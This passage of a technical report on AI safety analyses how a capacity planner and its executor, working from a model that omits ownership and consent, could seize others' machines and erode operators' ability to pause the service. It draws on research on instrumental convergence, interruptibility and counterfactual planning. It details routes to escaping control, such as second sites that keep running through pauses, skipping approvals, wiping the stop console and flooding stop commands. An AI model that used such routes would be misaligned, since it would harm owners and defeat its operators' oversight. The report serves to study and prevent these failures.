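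In the planner's model, all four cases raise `nodes` by one and `throughput` by 100, assuming the machines are equally fast. If customers' machines handled only 60 requests per second, refinements of the same action would differ in a tracked variable, and the abstraction would no longer be sound. The four cases also match only at the moment the machine starts. An owner can take a machine back an hour later, and the soundness guarantee doesn't cover this because it isn't part of any refinement of an action in the plan.

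Which machines the service ends up with depends on the executor's rule for choosing among refinements.

| Rule | Assigned | Rented | Another team's | Customers' | Total charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Fastest | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| First to succeed, in the order listed | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 266 |

The rule that chooses the cheapest option has the worst result. It takes seven machines from customers while four of the company's own stand idle, because customers' electricity costs the service nothing. The rule that chooses the fastest option, starting one machine after another, uses the other team's machines first, then the assigned pool, then the customers' machines. The charge doesn't affect this order, so it would be the same if customers' machines cost 500 each.

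An executor that takes the first option to succeed behaves well for nine machines, because it works down a sensibly ordered list and reaches the other team's machines only when the pool and the rental account are exhausted. But the order protects other people's machines only while the earlier options last. With thirteen `add_node` actions instead of ten, the same rule would take all three of the other team's machines and one from a customer. If the executor tries all the options at once and keeps whichever responds first, the order has no effect and the rule becomes the fastest rule.

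With only four `add_node` actions in the plan, the first-to-succeed rule stays within the assigned pool. An objective that always rewards another node will eventually exhaust any finite pool, but the rule that picks the cheapest option uses another team's machine for the first node, before the pool is exhausted.

The executor has the same freedom with `add_site`. New sites help uptime most when they share little with the existing ones, and someone else's premises are likely to have their own power supply and software. An executor that looks for the most independent site may therefore favour other people's buildings, even though its rule doesn't mention owners. This is an inference from the common-cause arithmetic, and renting space in a commercial data centre would also satisfy the rule.

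### Scripts, planners, language models and people

The rules above assume an executor with a fixed set of options and an explicit criterion. Real executors differ in how they get their options and in whether they represent ownership.

A fixed script is the simplest case. Its author decides in advance what adding a node means, for example taking the next machine from a file and stopping with an error at the end of the file. Such a script can seize resources only if its author wrote code that does so, perhaps without realizing it. A script that scans the network and uses any idle machine that responds has no list of owners, so it will take the other team's machines once the pool is empty. The mistake is in one condition, the script's test for `usable`, and a reviewer who knows the network can find it by reading the code.

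A lower-level planner searches for refinements instead of following a given one, using its own more detailed model, which may include network addresses, logins and the steps for installing software. The set of refinements is then everything that these steps can combine into. Vega-Brown and Roy similarly define their sets of paths by constraints, because there are infinitely many paths. Nobody lists the members of such a set, so nobody has checked each one. The designers may have entered the support login so that the system could repair customers' machines, and the action for starting the service so that it could use the pool. The search can combine the two and start the service on customers' machines. A constraint against using those machines prevents this only if someone thinks to add it and the low-level model represents who owns each machine.

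A language-model agent executing the plan can do whatever its commands and credentials allow. There is no written low-level model of the agent, so an engineer can't prove that the planner's model is a sound abstraction of what it will do. The agent's rule for choosing among actions is also implicit, and depends on its training and instructions. But the agent can represent what the planner's model omits, because it has learned from text in which people own computers and object to others using them. It can ask before it acts or report that the pool is empty, though the planner's model can't be used to determine whether it will. An instruction such as "carry out this plan and don't stop until there are 46 nodes" makes both less likely.

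People who receive the plan as a work order usually interpret it using what they know about property and the law. If told to add ten nodes when only four are available, most technicians would ask where to get the other six. That question makes up for a precondition missing from the planner's model. A contractor may not ask it if the company pays per node, or if the contractor assumes that whoever wrote the plan had already cleared the machines for use. In both cases a person decides to take the machines, or at least could have noticed that they were being taken, and the planner's model stays the same.

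A seizure by this route therefore has several contributors. The planner decides how many nodes to add but cannot choose between rented and seized ones. Whoever writes the mapping, or gives an open-ended executor its tools and logins, determines the possible ways to add a node. The executor picks the machine and in that sense chooses the seizure, though if the executor is a script, its author made the real decision. An ambitious objective makes the executor face this choice more often, but it leads to a seizure only if seizing a node is one of the available options and the selection rule picks it.

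### A closed list of refinements

One way to prevent such seizures is to let the executor run only refinements from a fixed list, each checked to confirm that it takes nothing without consent in any state where it can run. Executing a plan then means running a sequence of checked refinements, so no plan can lead to seizure through its refinements, whatever its length or the objective that produced it. This holds even if the planner's model doesn't represent owners.

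The condition "in any state in which it can run" is hard to meet. Renting one machine may be fine while renting a hundred is not, so the check has to cover rentals up to the account's limit. Consent can also lapse. If the company reassigns a machine from the pool to another team and nobody updates the list of approved methods, a refinement that was harmless when it was checked now takes that team's machine. The executor must also be unable to use methods that aren't on the list. A language-model agent that is given the list and an unrestricted command line can still use any other method.

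In the example, if the list includes only the assigned pool and the rental account, nine machines are available. The tenth `add_node` fails, so the service has 45 nodes instead of the 46 that the planner's model predicts. The planner will keep producing plans that fail at the same point until someone adds the limit to its model or the executor reports the failure to it.

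## What follows when ownership, price and consent are missing from the model

A closed list of refinements protects owners by limiting what the executor can do. Without such a list, a planner has reason to disturb things its model leaves out if they draw on the same resources as the plan, such as a customer's own work on a customer's machine. It has no reason to disturb omitted things that are unconnected with the plan, such as the colour of the machines. Two sets of theorems make this precise, though both concern agents with more freedom than most schedulers have.

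### Goals that leave something out

Klassen and colleagues, who count any real-world change that the goal did not prescribe as a side effect, list six situations in which people write goals that omit something they care about. Each has a counterpart in the service planner (the counterparts are invented):

1. The designer doesn't realize that the effect is possible. Nobody remembers that the support login would also let the executor start the service on customers' machines.
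2. The designer understands both the world and the model but misjudges how they correspond. `nodes` counts every machine that runs the service, and the designer thinks it counts the company's machines.
3. The designer doesn't know all the variables. A model learned from data has an `owner` variable, and whoever writes the goal has never come across it.
4. The model has no vocabulary for the effect.
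5. The model wrongly shows the effect as impossible. It records owners, but its `add_node` always uses a machine from the assigned pool.
6. An untrained user expects common sense. To that user "add capacity" obviously excludes theft, as it would to a colleague.

Klassen and colleagues expect incomplete goals to become more common as planners use learned models. In the past, the same people usually built the model and the goal together, so the two matched. The service planner's model and goal also match, but that doesn't help because neither represents owners. A large learned model could do better, since it may contain a variable for ownership that an algorithm can use even if whoever wrote the goal overlooked it.

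A designer who foresees an effect that the model can't express could exclude it indirectly, for instance by writing a limit of forty nodes into the goal. But that limit also rules out legitimate rentals, and it doesn't stop an executor that chooses customers' machines because they are cheaper.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who draft contracts, since both must translate their intentions into something others can implement. Economists have long recognized that contracts leave things out because drafters make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking everything through takes a lot of effort. The service planner's designer may have left out consent for the last reason, since tracking what every machine's owner has agreed to takes work and the planner runs without that information.

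Seizing a resource differs from the usual examples of side effects because the side effect itself achieves the goal. In a planning problem that Klassen and colleagues describe, a robot truck driving to a factory leaks oil that blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The leak doesn't help the truck reach the factory, so the truck can clean up a few patches and still achieve its goal. But when the service takes a customer's machine to gain a node, the executor can't return the machine and keep the node. It has to find another machine or finish with fewer nodes.

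### An agent that is indifferent to part of its world

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent whose universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and it can assign resources from a common pool to make more actions available there. Actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's score is the sum of one term per region, calculated from the region's final state, and the agent chooses the feasible strategy with the highest score. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there.

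An agent might seem likely to leave such a region alone. Whether it does depends on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch. This is a series of actions in the region that returns everything it uses at each step and yields something new at least once. They prove two main results about an indifferent agent:

- If the agent has an optimal strategy that leaves enough resources free for a cheap lunch, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
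- If the resources from a cheap lunch also allow a higher score than the agent could otherwise reach, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

Collecting extra resources never makes the agent worse off, and if they help at all, it does worse by not collecting them. This second result holds even if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

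"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" gives the example of an agent in a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its score is a weighted count of the 1s, with one weight for each region. Suppose there are two regions of four bits each, every bit in the first is 0, and the second has a weight of zero. The agent can burn two bits in the first region and flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns the four bits in the second region instead, it can flip all four bits in the first, for a score of 4. Giving the second region a positive weight doesn't protect it either. The agent then burns its bits or sets them to 1, leaving at most one 0, regardless of what anyone living there would prefer.

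In the service example, customers' machines are the region whose state does not itself affect the score. Suppose the service has forty machines, can rent ten more, and needs fifty to meet demand. If the score counts only throughput, and we ignore small charges, some optimal strategies use customers' machines and others rent, because having more than fifty machines doesn't raise the score. If the score rises with every machine, every optimal strategy uses customers' machines as well as the rented ones. Using a customer's machine costs the service 1 in network traffic, and even this small charge means it doesn't qualify as a cheap lunch if money is one of the resources. Using another team's idle machines does qualify, because the service isn't charged for them.

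Some critics of Omohundro's argument have suggested that powerful systems would trade with people, or would ignore them because resources are plentiful elsewhere. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades only while trading yields more than taking. Plentiful resources elsewhere don't protect people either, because an agent that can use both those resources and people's will collect both unless taking from people uses up more resources than it gains. Likewise, a large rental market protects the service's customers only if the service stops needing nodes or gains more by renting them than by taking them.

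Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is close to omniscient, and that the theorems may have little bearing on which strategies a limited program would find. The agent also stands outside its universe, which they consider unrealistic. A more important difference for the service planner is that their agent, though indifferent to the region, has a complete description of what it can gain there, which the planner lacks. The theorems apply at most to the planner and executor together, and only if the two come close to the best result that is feasible in the world, so they do not cover a script that draws from the assigned pool and then stops. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also use "seize" more broadly than this report defines seizure, because they include any action that enlarges the agent's pool, and their model has no owners who could agree or refuse.

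### Omitted quantities that share a resource

A quantity missing from the planner's model is also missing from its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study objectives with this kind of gap. A person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that covers only J of them, with J smaller than L. They make the following assumptions:

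- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The robot's objective is continuous and rises with every attribute that it covers.
- All attributes share a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state of the world and C is a continuous function that rises with every attribute. Once the world reaches the limit, more of one attribute requires less of another.
- Each attribute has a lower bound, below which it can't fall.
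- The robot changes the world gradually through feasible states, and its score eventually approaches the best attainable value or rises without limit.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. To see why, suppose one of them were still above it. The robot could lower that attribute a little, which would loosen the shared constraint and let it raise an attribute that its objective covers. Its score would go up, so the state wasn't final.

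Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof holds regardless of what the robot represents, because its only assumption about the robot is that the robot's score keeps improving until it approaches the best attainable value. A planner with no variable for customers, together with an executor that keeps finding machines, can satisfy that assumption, so the result is more useful here than one about an agent with a complete world model. The proof also depends heavily on its assumption about the constraint. An omitted attribute that uses no resources, such as the colour of the machines, doesn't fit that assumption, and the proof gives no reason for it to change.

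Ownership and consent don't fit the theorem directly either, because they aren't quantities that the service uses up. It uses up machine time that an owner could have had. Whether this is a seizure depends on who owns the machine and whether they agreed, but the theorem applies equally to rented and stolen machines.

Ending at the lower bound also isn't necessarily bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it may even be optimal. Their second theorem identifies when it becomes disastrous. For any utility level, any incomplete objective and any omitted attribute, the person's utility eventually falls to that level or below, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds if and only if, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world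 must be either impossible or undesirable.

They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can total at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The system's objective covers only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure than well-being. Utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started, and the same happens whichever two attributes the objective covers. If all lower bounds are zero, five units of each attribute would give a utility of 20, but the system ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and quality and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1.

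### A hundred shared machines

Suppose the service shares 100 machines with a research group. Let x be the number of machines that run the service and y the number left to the group. Then x + y ≤ 100, and neither can be negative. The planner's model contains x, under the name `nodes`, and the limit of 100, but not the group. If the score rises with x, the optimum is x = 100, which leaves y = 0.

This holds for any score that always rises with x, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem gives the same result. To measure the loss from this allocation, suppose a user with n machines gets a value of 10√n from them, so each additional machine adds less value than the one before.

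| Service's machines | Group's machines | Value to the service | Value to the group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 44.7 | 89.4 | 134.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
| 80 | 20 | 89.4 | 44.7 | 134.2 |
| 99 | 1 | 99.5 | 10.0 | 109.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

If the service starts with 20 machines, the first 30 it adds raise the total. A manager who checked at that point would conclude that the planner was working well. Past 80 machines, the total is lower than at the start. The last machine brings the service 0.5 and takes 10 from the group, but the planner still adds it because its score includes only the 0.5. In the worst case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider, the robot destroys an arbitrarily large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny improvement in its objective.

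The total can't fall below 100 in this example, because the group can't have fewer than zero machines. The second theorem would imply a much worse outcome only if some omitted quantity could fall much further, for instance if the group lost years of data along with its machines.

The result also changes if additional machines stop raising the score. If 60 of the 100 machines meet all demand and only throughput counts, the group gets anywhere from 0 to 40, depending on how the program breaks ties. If each machine is worth 2 to the service and 1 to the group, however many each already has, giving all 100 to the service produces the highest total value. That allocation may still be a seizure if the group owned 80 of the machines and nobody asked the group's permission.

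Adding price, ownership or consent to the model has different effects. Suppose the planner maximizes the service's value minus a price p for each machine. The optimum is x = 25/p² as long as that is below 100. At a price of 0.5 or less, the service still uses all 100 machines. At about 0.71, which is what one more machine is worth to a group that has fifty, it uses fifty. So a price can protect a user whom the model doesn't represent, but it has to reflect what that user loses. With only a variable for ownership added, the planner would correctly predict that it will end up with eighty of the group's machines and still choose the same plan. A precondition for consent keeps the plan from taking more machines than the group has granted, even at a price of zero.

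### Two diagrams of one service

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph. Its points are the decision, the score and the other variables, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to find out what an agent has reason to control. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can influence its score by influencing that variable. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the score.

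The chain has to start at the decision because an agent can only use what it can affect. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) criticize an older definition that lacked this condition. Under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so.

The service looks different depending on whether we draw it from the planner's model or from the world:

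```
From the planner's model:

plan --> nodes --> throughput --> score

From the world:

plan --> use of customers' machines --> nodes --> throughput --> score
                    |
                    v
          customers' own work
```

In the diagram from the planner's model, the test finds an incentive to control `nodes` and `throughput`. An auditor can't apply the test to customers' machines there because the diagram has no point for them. In the diagram from the world, the plan affects the score through its use of customers' machines, so the diagram allows an incentive to control those machines. Customers' own work also suffers, but the diagram allows no incentive to control that work because the score doesn't depend on it.

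Klassen and colleagues' definition would count both the taking and the lost work as side effects, because the goal prescribes neither. In the diagram from the world, by contrast, the taking is a means to a higher score and only the lost work is a by-product. Everitt and colleagues state that their incentives don't cover by-products, even when every optimal policy causes them. A system can therefore have no incentive to harm customers' work even though every optimal plan harms it.

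A chain of arrows also shows only that an incentive is possible. If the company's own forty machines meet all demand and the score counts only throughput, customers' machines can't raise the score and the incentive disappears, although the diagram is the same. The test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it assumes that whoever draws the diagram knows the causes. An engineer who has forgotten the support login will leave out the arrow from the plan to customers' machines. Everitt, Fox and colleagues cite a result, in an introduction for the Causal Incentives Working Group, that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model, so watching the system may not correct the engineer's mistake.

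*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) applies similar diagrams to intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be just as satisfied with another action that was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't light the fire if the money were coming anyway, so he intends to get the money. But he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

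Whether a planner intends to take a customer's machines can depend on whose model of the world the diagram shows. Ward and colleagues use a well-known example from philosophy in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, the uncle and the pedestrian are two people, so he did not intend to kill the man he ran over. The service planner's model has the opposite fault because it combines machines with different owners into one number. Judged by that model, the planner intends to raise `nodes` and can't intend to take anything from a customer.

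Ward and colleagues also define intention from behaviour in the actual world, and they prove that the two definitions agree if the agent is robustly optimal, which involves adapting its behaviour when relevant facts change. The planner isn't robustly optimal, because its plan stays the same even if all the customers' machines are already running the service, unless someone enters those machines in `nodes`. It is therefore correct to conclude that the planner has no bad intentions, but that conclusion doesn't protect the customers.

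### Access to the resource

In both sets of theorems, the agent can actually access the resources it takes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares let their agent choose only among feasible strategies, so it takes nothing from a region where it has no useful action. Access can itself be a resource in their model. In their space travel example, the agent cannot affect distant regions until it has obtained what the journey requires. A stored login similarly lets the executor use machines that it otherwise could not. The service planner has no action for obtaining logins, but a lower-level planner acting as executor might.

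In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the lower bounds represent limits on access. Suppose the system that allocates the 100 machines reserves 40 for the research group, and the executor can't change this. The group's lower bound is then 40 instead of 0, and by the theorem, the group ends up with exactly 40. This holds even if the planner's model omits the reservation, because a plan for 100 machines fails when the executor requests the sixty-first. But if the executor has an administrator's login for the allocation system, it can cancel the reservation, and the bound returns to 0.

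## How escape from human control can appear as higher uptime

The people who run the service can also lose their ability to stop it, which the planner's model does not represent. The model does include `uptime`, which falls whenever they pause the service, and this can lower the planner's score. A plan that raises the score may therefore weaken their control.

### How an intervention becomes a number

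Such a model can represent human intervention as downtime, delay or a failure rate. Downtime is the most direct of these, and engineers who run large computing jobs already record interventions this way. *TrainMover* (2024), which describes a system for training AI models on large clusters, counts scheduled maintenance and hardware failures as "interruptions". *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) tabulates manual restarts alongside failures, and measures a job by its productive training time divided by total elapsed time. An engineer who orders a restart lowers that ratio just as a broken machine does. Both papers aim at quicker recovery, and neither describes a system that tries to avoid its engineers.

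Approval delays can have a similar effect. Suppose a manager has to approve each new site and usually takes two days. A model fitted to past records may represent the approval only as two extra days in the duration of `add_site`. An executor that picks the fastest refinement will then favour refinements that skip the manager, just as it would favour those that use a faster builder.

Or suppose the manager refuses one request in five, and the model gives `add_site` a success probability of 0.8. If the planner treats attempts as independent, it calculates a probability of 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, that at least one of three requests will succeed. After a refusal, it will probably ask again, which is sensible when a machine sometimes fails to start but not when a person has said no.

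Researchers also model human intervention as a random event. *Discovering Agents* (2022) models a human override as a chance variable between an agent's decision and the next state. In one environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. One tile may interrupt the agent, and a button disables the interruption. The aim is to build agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". In the version used in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the tile freezes the agent in half of all episodes. The direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 if the agent gets through, while the detour to the button takes 12 steps and scores 38. The detour has the higher expected score if a frozen episode scores less than 34. No person appears on the grid, so the interruption amounts to a 50% failure rate, which the agent can remove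 by giving up 4 points.

An agent that learns from experience must also have lost reward to interruptions before it can learn to prevent them. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a simulated agent trained without interruptions never disabled the stop button, even though a person pressed it 50 times after training and its total reward fell from 9,967 to 5,655. Whether an agent learns to resist also depends on its learning algorithm. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analysed what common algorithms eventually learn when a supervisor overrides their actions, and found that some ignore the overrides completely, while others try to varying degrees to avoid those that reduce reward.

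### Ten hours of pauses

Suppose the service was down for 12 hours last year. Hardware faults caused 2 of those hours, and the operators caused the other 10 by pausing the service to inspect or change it. The company logs both as outages. A year has 8,760 hours, so uptime was 1 − 12/8,760, or 99.863%.

The table compares some possible changes, with a year of full availability again worth 1,000,000. The figures are invented and based on a second site having 2 hours of hardware faults a year, independent of those at the first.

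| Change | Outage per year | Uptime | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 99.863% | 0 |
| No more hardware faults | 10 hours | 99.886% | 228 |
| Second site that stops during pauses | about 10 hours | 99.886% | 228 |
| Running through pauses, same hardware faults | 2 hours | 99.977% | 1,142 |
| Second site that runs through pauses | about 10 seconds | 99.99997% | 1,370 |

Running through the pauses adds five times as much uptime as removing every hardware fault. A second site that runs through them adds slightly more, because it also covers nearly all the hardware faults.

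Suppose a second site costs 350 a year, including its first node. The planner buys it only if it keeps running when the operators pause the service, because otherwise it isn't worth the money. The planner has then bought independence from its operators, but this looks like redundancy because the plan contains only an `add_site` action with a high expected uptime.

The planner can make this choice using only an estimate of how often two sites are down together, without representing pauses at all. An engineer can calculate that estimate from outage logs. In those logs, a pause that reaches both sites looks like any other common-cause failure, and it would account for 10 of the 12 hours. Reliability engineers normally try to remove such shared causes, but in this case the shared cause is the operators' switch.

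Operators may want a second site to keep serving customers while they pause the first to install an update. But if they pause the service because it is sending customers the wrong data, the second site will keep sending it. The log records 10 hours in either case. Whether the operators have lost control also depends on whether they can stop the second site separately, which is less likely if the executor has opened it on someone else's premises.

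### Human override as a cost

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a single-author preprint, makes a general argument of this kind. Let X be how much of its goal an agent expects to achieve if nobody intervenes, v the probability that people intervene, and L the expected loss if they do. The agent then expects to achieve X − vL, which falls as v rises. This holds for any goal that takes time and requires the agent to keep operating, as long as L is positive. Clark calls the result nearly analytic, meaning it follows almost directly from the definitions.

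The argument applies only if the agent treats interventions as correcting nothing. Clark calls such an agent settled. An agent that is uncertain about its goal may prefer to keep its off-switch, because a person's decision to use the switch is evidence about the goal. Even an agent that is certain of its goal can benefit if people catch its mistakes.

The service planner has no reason to keep the pauses because its model has no link from pauses to later faults. Suppose the operators' inspections prevent 15 hours of faults a year. Without pauses, the service would be down for 17 hours instead of 12, so a model that included this link would give the planner a reason to keep them. But the planner would still have no reason to keep a pause that doesn't improve uptime, such as one the operators order because the service is running on customers' machines.

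Clark also assumes an agent that can model the people who might intervene, which the service planner can't do. Only the subtraction carries over to the planner, where it also applies to hardware faults. Clark acknowledges that hardware failure and competing agents reduce progress toward any long-running goal in the same way. He argues that people are different because an agent can manage them, they supply what it runs on, and they gave it its task. The service model includes none of this, so the planner treats an hour's pause the same as an hour's power cut.

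A positive cost doesn't determine what an agent will do about it. Clark considers several responses, including accepting the cost, becoming indispensable, influencing the people and removing their power. He also describes bypass, in which the agent moves its work to infrastructure that people don't control. The second site resembles a bypass, although nobody intended it as one. Apart from any loss of resources that people had supplied, Clark's formula for the net gain from a response is

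R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

Here q is the probability that the response works, Δ is the loss it avoids if it works, c is the loss from carrying it out, p is the probability that it provokes people to intervene, d′ is the loss if they do, and d is the expected loss from doing nothing.

The service planner's model can't represent a provoked response, so p is zero. The second site adds 1,370 and subtracts 350, for a net gain of 1,020. If there is a 1 in 500 chance that the operators discover a site they can't pause and respond by shutting everything down for a year, then p = 0.002 and d′ = 1,000,000, and the net gain becomes a loss of about 980. An agent that understood its operators might therefore decide not to open the second site, while the service planner would open it. The planner also can't attempt anything that requires understanding people, such as persuading the operators to pause less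 often.

Clark's more original claim is that even a goal defined by human welfare may fail to protect human control. Such a goal rules out harming the population as a whole, but taking control away from the few people who hold the switch reduces total welfare very little. Clark puts their number at roughly 20,000 out of 8.1 billion, which limits the loss to about 0.00025% of the total. The calculation assumes that welfare is added up person by person, that only the overseers' own loss counts, and that the agent is settled. Clark accepts that the result can fail if any of these assumptions does. *The Queen's Dilemma* (2024) suggests more loosely that even perfectly aligned systems might come to restrict human agency. The service planner's objective doesn't mention welfare, so the argument about the planner doesn't depend on Clark's claim.

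Clark also gave the premises of the basic argument to eight AI models from different developers and asked what followed. By the strict count, six of the models derived both the loss and the reason to make intervention less likely in most of their answers. A single language model scored the answers. Clark says the result establishes nothing about what any deployed system wants, and that finding out would require tests in which models actually face a shutdown.

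### A check tied to one vocabulary

Developers could add a check that rejects any plan to avoid oversight. Soares (2023) argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* that such a check can miss the same plan when it is described more abstractly. In his invented story, an AI sends instructions to a laboratory, where people review the long ones before anyone carries them out. Training has taught the AI not to think about getting around the reviewers. But the review also delays responses, and reducing delays is an ordinary part of the AI's work. Once the AI restates the problem abstractly, the trained restraint "can fail to bind to the abstractly-represented plan".

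Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't test it. He argues that the abstract methods are hard to prohibit because the AI needs them for ordinary problems. Mark Xu of the research organisation ARC objected that the story seems to describe an AI that doesn't understand the consequences of its actions. He also asked why the AI wouldn't find a much more mundane way round the restriction. Soares disagreed with the first point, saying an AI may understand its own reasoning but not care to report it.

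Xu's description is correct for the service planner, since the planner's model doesn't represent that `add_site` can weaken the operators' control. The planner also doesn't need to restate anything in abstract terms, because its designers wrote the model that way from the start. A filter that searches plans for attempts to avoid operators will find only `add_site`, and banning that action would also prevent the company from building ordinary backup sites. The check has to examine the particular site that the executor opens and whether the operators can pause it.

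### A control terminal as spare parts

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes deliberately leaving human control out of a planner's model. The agent chooses its actions in a "planning world" that its designers made different from the real one, then performs them in reality. In the planning world, pressing the emergency stop button does not affect what the agent can do. The agent gains nothing there by preventing anyone from pressing it, so it has no direct incentive to protect itself from the real button.

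Like Holtman's planning world, the service planner's model has no stop switch, but it still counts the downtime from stops, which Holtman's leaves out. Holtman defines an agent as indifferent to a variable if the agent's best expected score stays the same no matter what determines that variable. The service planner is not indifferent to pauses, because with a single site its uptime is 99.863% with the 10 hours of pauses and 99.977% without them.

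Another of Holtman's designs has an input terminal through which people can update the agent's goal. An ordinary planner that makes paperclips could gain by entering a new goal that gives it an enormous score. Holtman prevents this by having the agent evaluate its whole planned future using the goal it had at the start. The terminal's future signal then does not affect the score, so the agent has no reason to manipulate it.

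However, the agent is indifferent only to the signal. Holtman points out that it might still take the terminal apart for spare parts or turn it into scrap metal for more paperclips. He proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and ensuring that the agent always has an easier-to-get supply of the same materials nearby. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems imply that this may not be enough if every additional paperclip raises the score.

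Holtman describes other ways the safeguards can fail. The agent might mispredict the effects of an action and damage a safeguard by accident, or it might have an incentive to control the stop button because that would help it coerce people. It might also build a second agent without the safeguards, which would keep running after people had stopped the first. Holtman considers this last problem unsolved. The service's second site is similar, although it isn't an agent, because the service keeps running there even when the operators' switch works at the first site. No technique provably reduces these risks to zero, so Holtman recommends several independent layers of protection.

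### Excluding planned stops from uptime

The company could stop counting pauses as outages. If it removes the 10 hours from the calculation, uptime becomes 8,748/8,750, or 99.977%. A second site then gains only about 229 a year by covering hardware faults, whether or not it runs through pauses. This is less than its price of 350, so the planner no longer buys it. Excluding pauses solves the problem in the original example, if the company does it correctly.

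First, the company has to know which outages are pauses. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies the same requirement for groups of learning agents. Independent learners can't distinguish interrupted steps from normal ones on their own, but if a signal marks each interruption, they can exclude those steps from learning. The label also has to depend on who ordered the stop. *TrainMover* classifies scheduled maintenance as planned because the system gets advance notice. An operator's emergency stop may matter most, but it usually comes without notice, so a rule based on notice would count it as an outage.

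The company also has to exclude pauses from every term of the objective. At 4,000 requests per second, a 10-hour pause leaves 144 million requests unserved. If the score includes the year's total throughput, running through pauses still raises the score. Soares's story has a similar gap, because the developers keep interrupted cases out of the AI's training but leave in the delays that review causes elsewhere.

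Excluding pauses from the uptime calculation can even give a planner a reason to seek them, because a hardware fault during a pause no longer lowers uptime. A planner that can request maintenance could raise its score by doing so whenever a fault seemed likely. *AI Safety Gridworlds* calls for agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions, but exclusion guarantees only that they don't avoid them.

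Suppose the company gets all of this right. The operators pause the service from a console that runs on a small server, which is idle for most of the year. The server accepts a login from the company's network and costs the service nothing to use. An executor looking for the cheapest available machine could wipe it and turn it into a node. The planner's score would rise because the service had another node, but the operators could no longer pause the service.

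Before the exclusion, losing the console would also have raised the score by preventing 10 hours of pauses. The exclusion removes that reward of 1,142 a year, but taking the node still raises the score, and losing the console does not lower it. This is a data-centre version of Holtman's terminal problem. A plan could also fill the network link that carries the operators' stop commands, so that they arrive too late. Both cases are illustrations and depend on the stop mechanism sharing a resource with the service.

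*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts an agent as interruptible only if people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions and the agent can't tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. It recommends that developers build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as system-level privileges. For the service, this would mean putting the console on a server and network link that the executor can't access, and connecting every new site to the console before the site takes traffic.

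## How much a planner could take from owners it does not represent

Keeping the stop mechanism out of the executor's reach protects the operators. Other owners can protect themselves more simply, by noticing a loss and taking their property back. For example, a customer whose machine has become slow can find an unfamiliar program on it, stop the program and call the company. The planner's model contains no customers, so the planner cannot anticipate the call, hide the program or prepare an answer. If this objection is right, the planner's seizures should be small and easy to see, and owners should reverse them quickly.

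### Owners who notice

The objection relies on a distinction that Carlsmith (2021) draws in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* between harms that are hard to clean up, such as contamination from a nuclear accident, and systems that would try to avoid the clean-up. Carlsmith worries mainly about such systems, and he ties this worry to strategic awareness. A system is strategically aware if its model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. It could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had access to more computing power or resisted being turned off.

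The service planner's model represents one effect of more computing power, which is that each added node handles 100 more requests per second, but it has no terms for being turned off. By Carlsmith's definition, the planner therefore lacks strategic awareness, as does the Go program AlphaGo, whose model covers only the board. Carlsmith first put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% and raised it to over 10% in May 2022, but his estimate covers only systems with strategic awareness. He writes that other systems can also do a lot of harm, but that the harm is more easily limited to what they can do with the power they already have, and that they won't fight to keep that power when people intervene.

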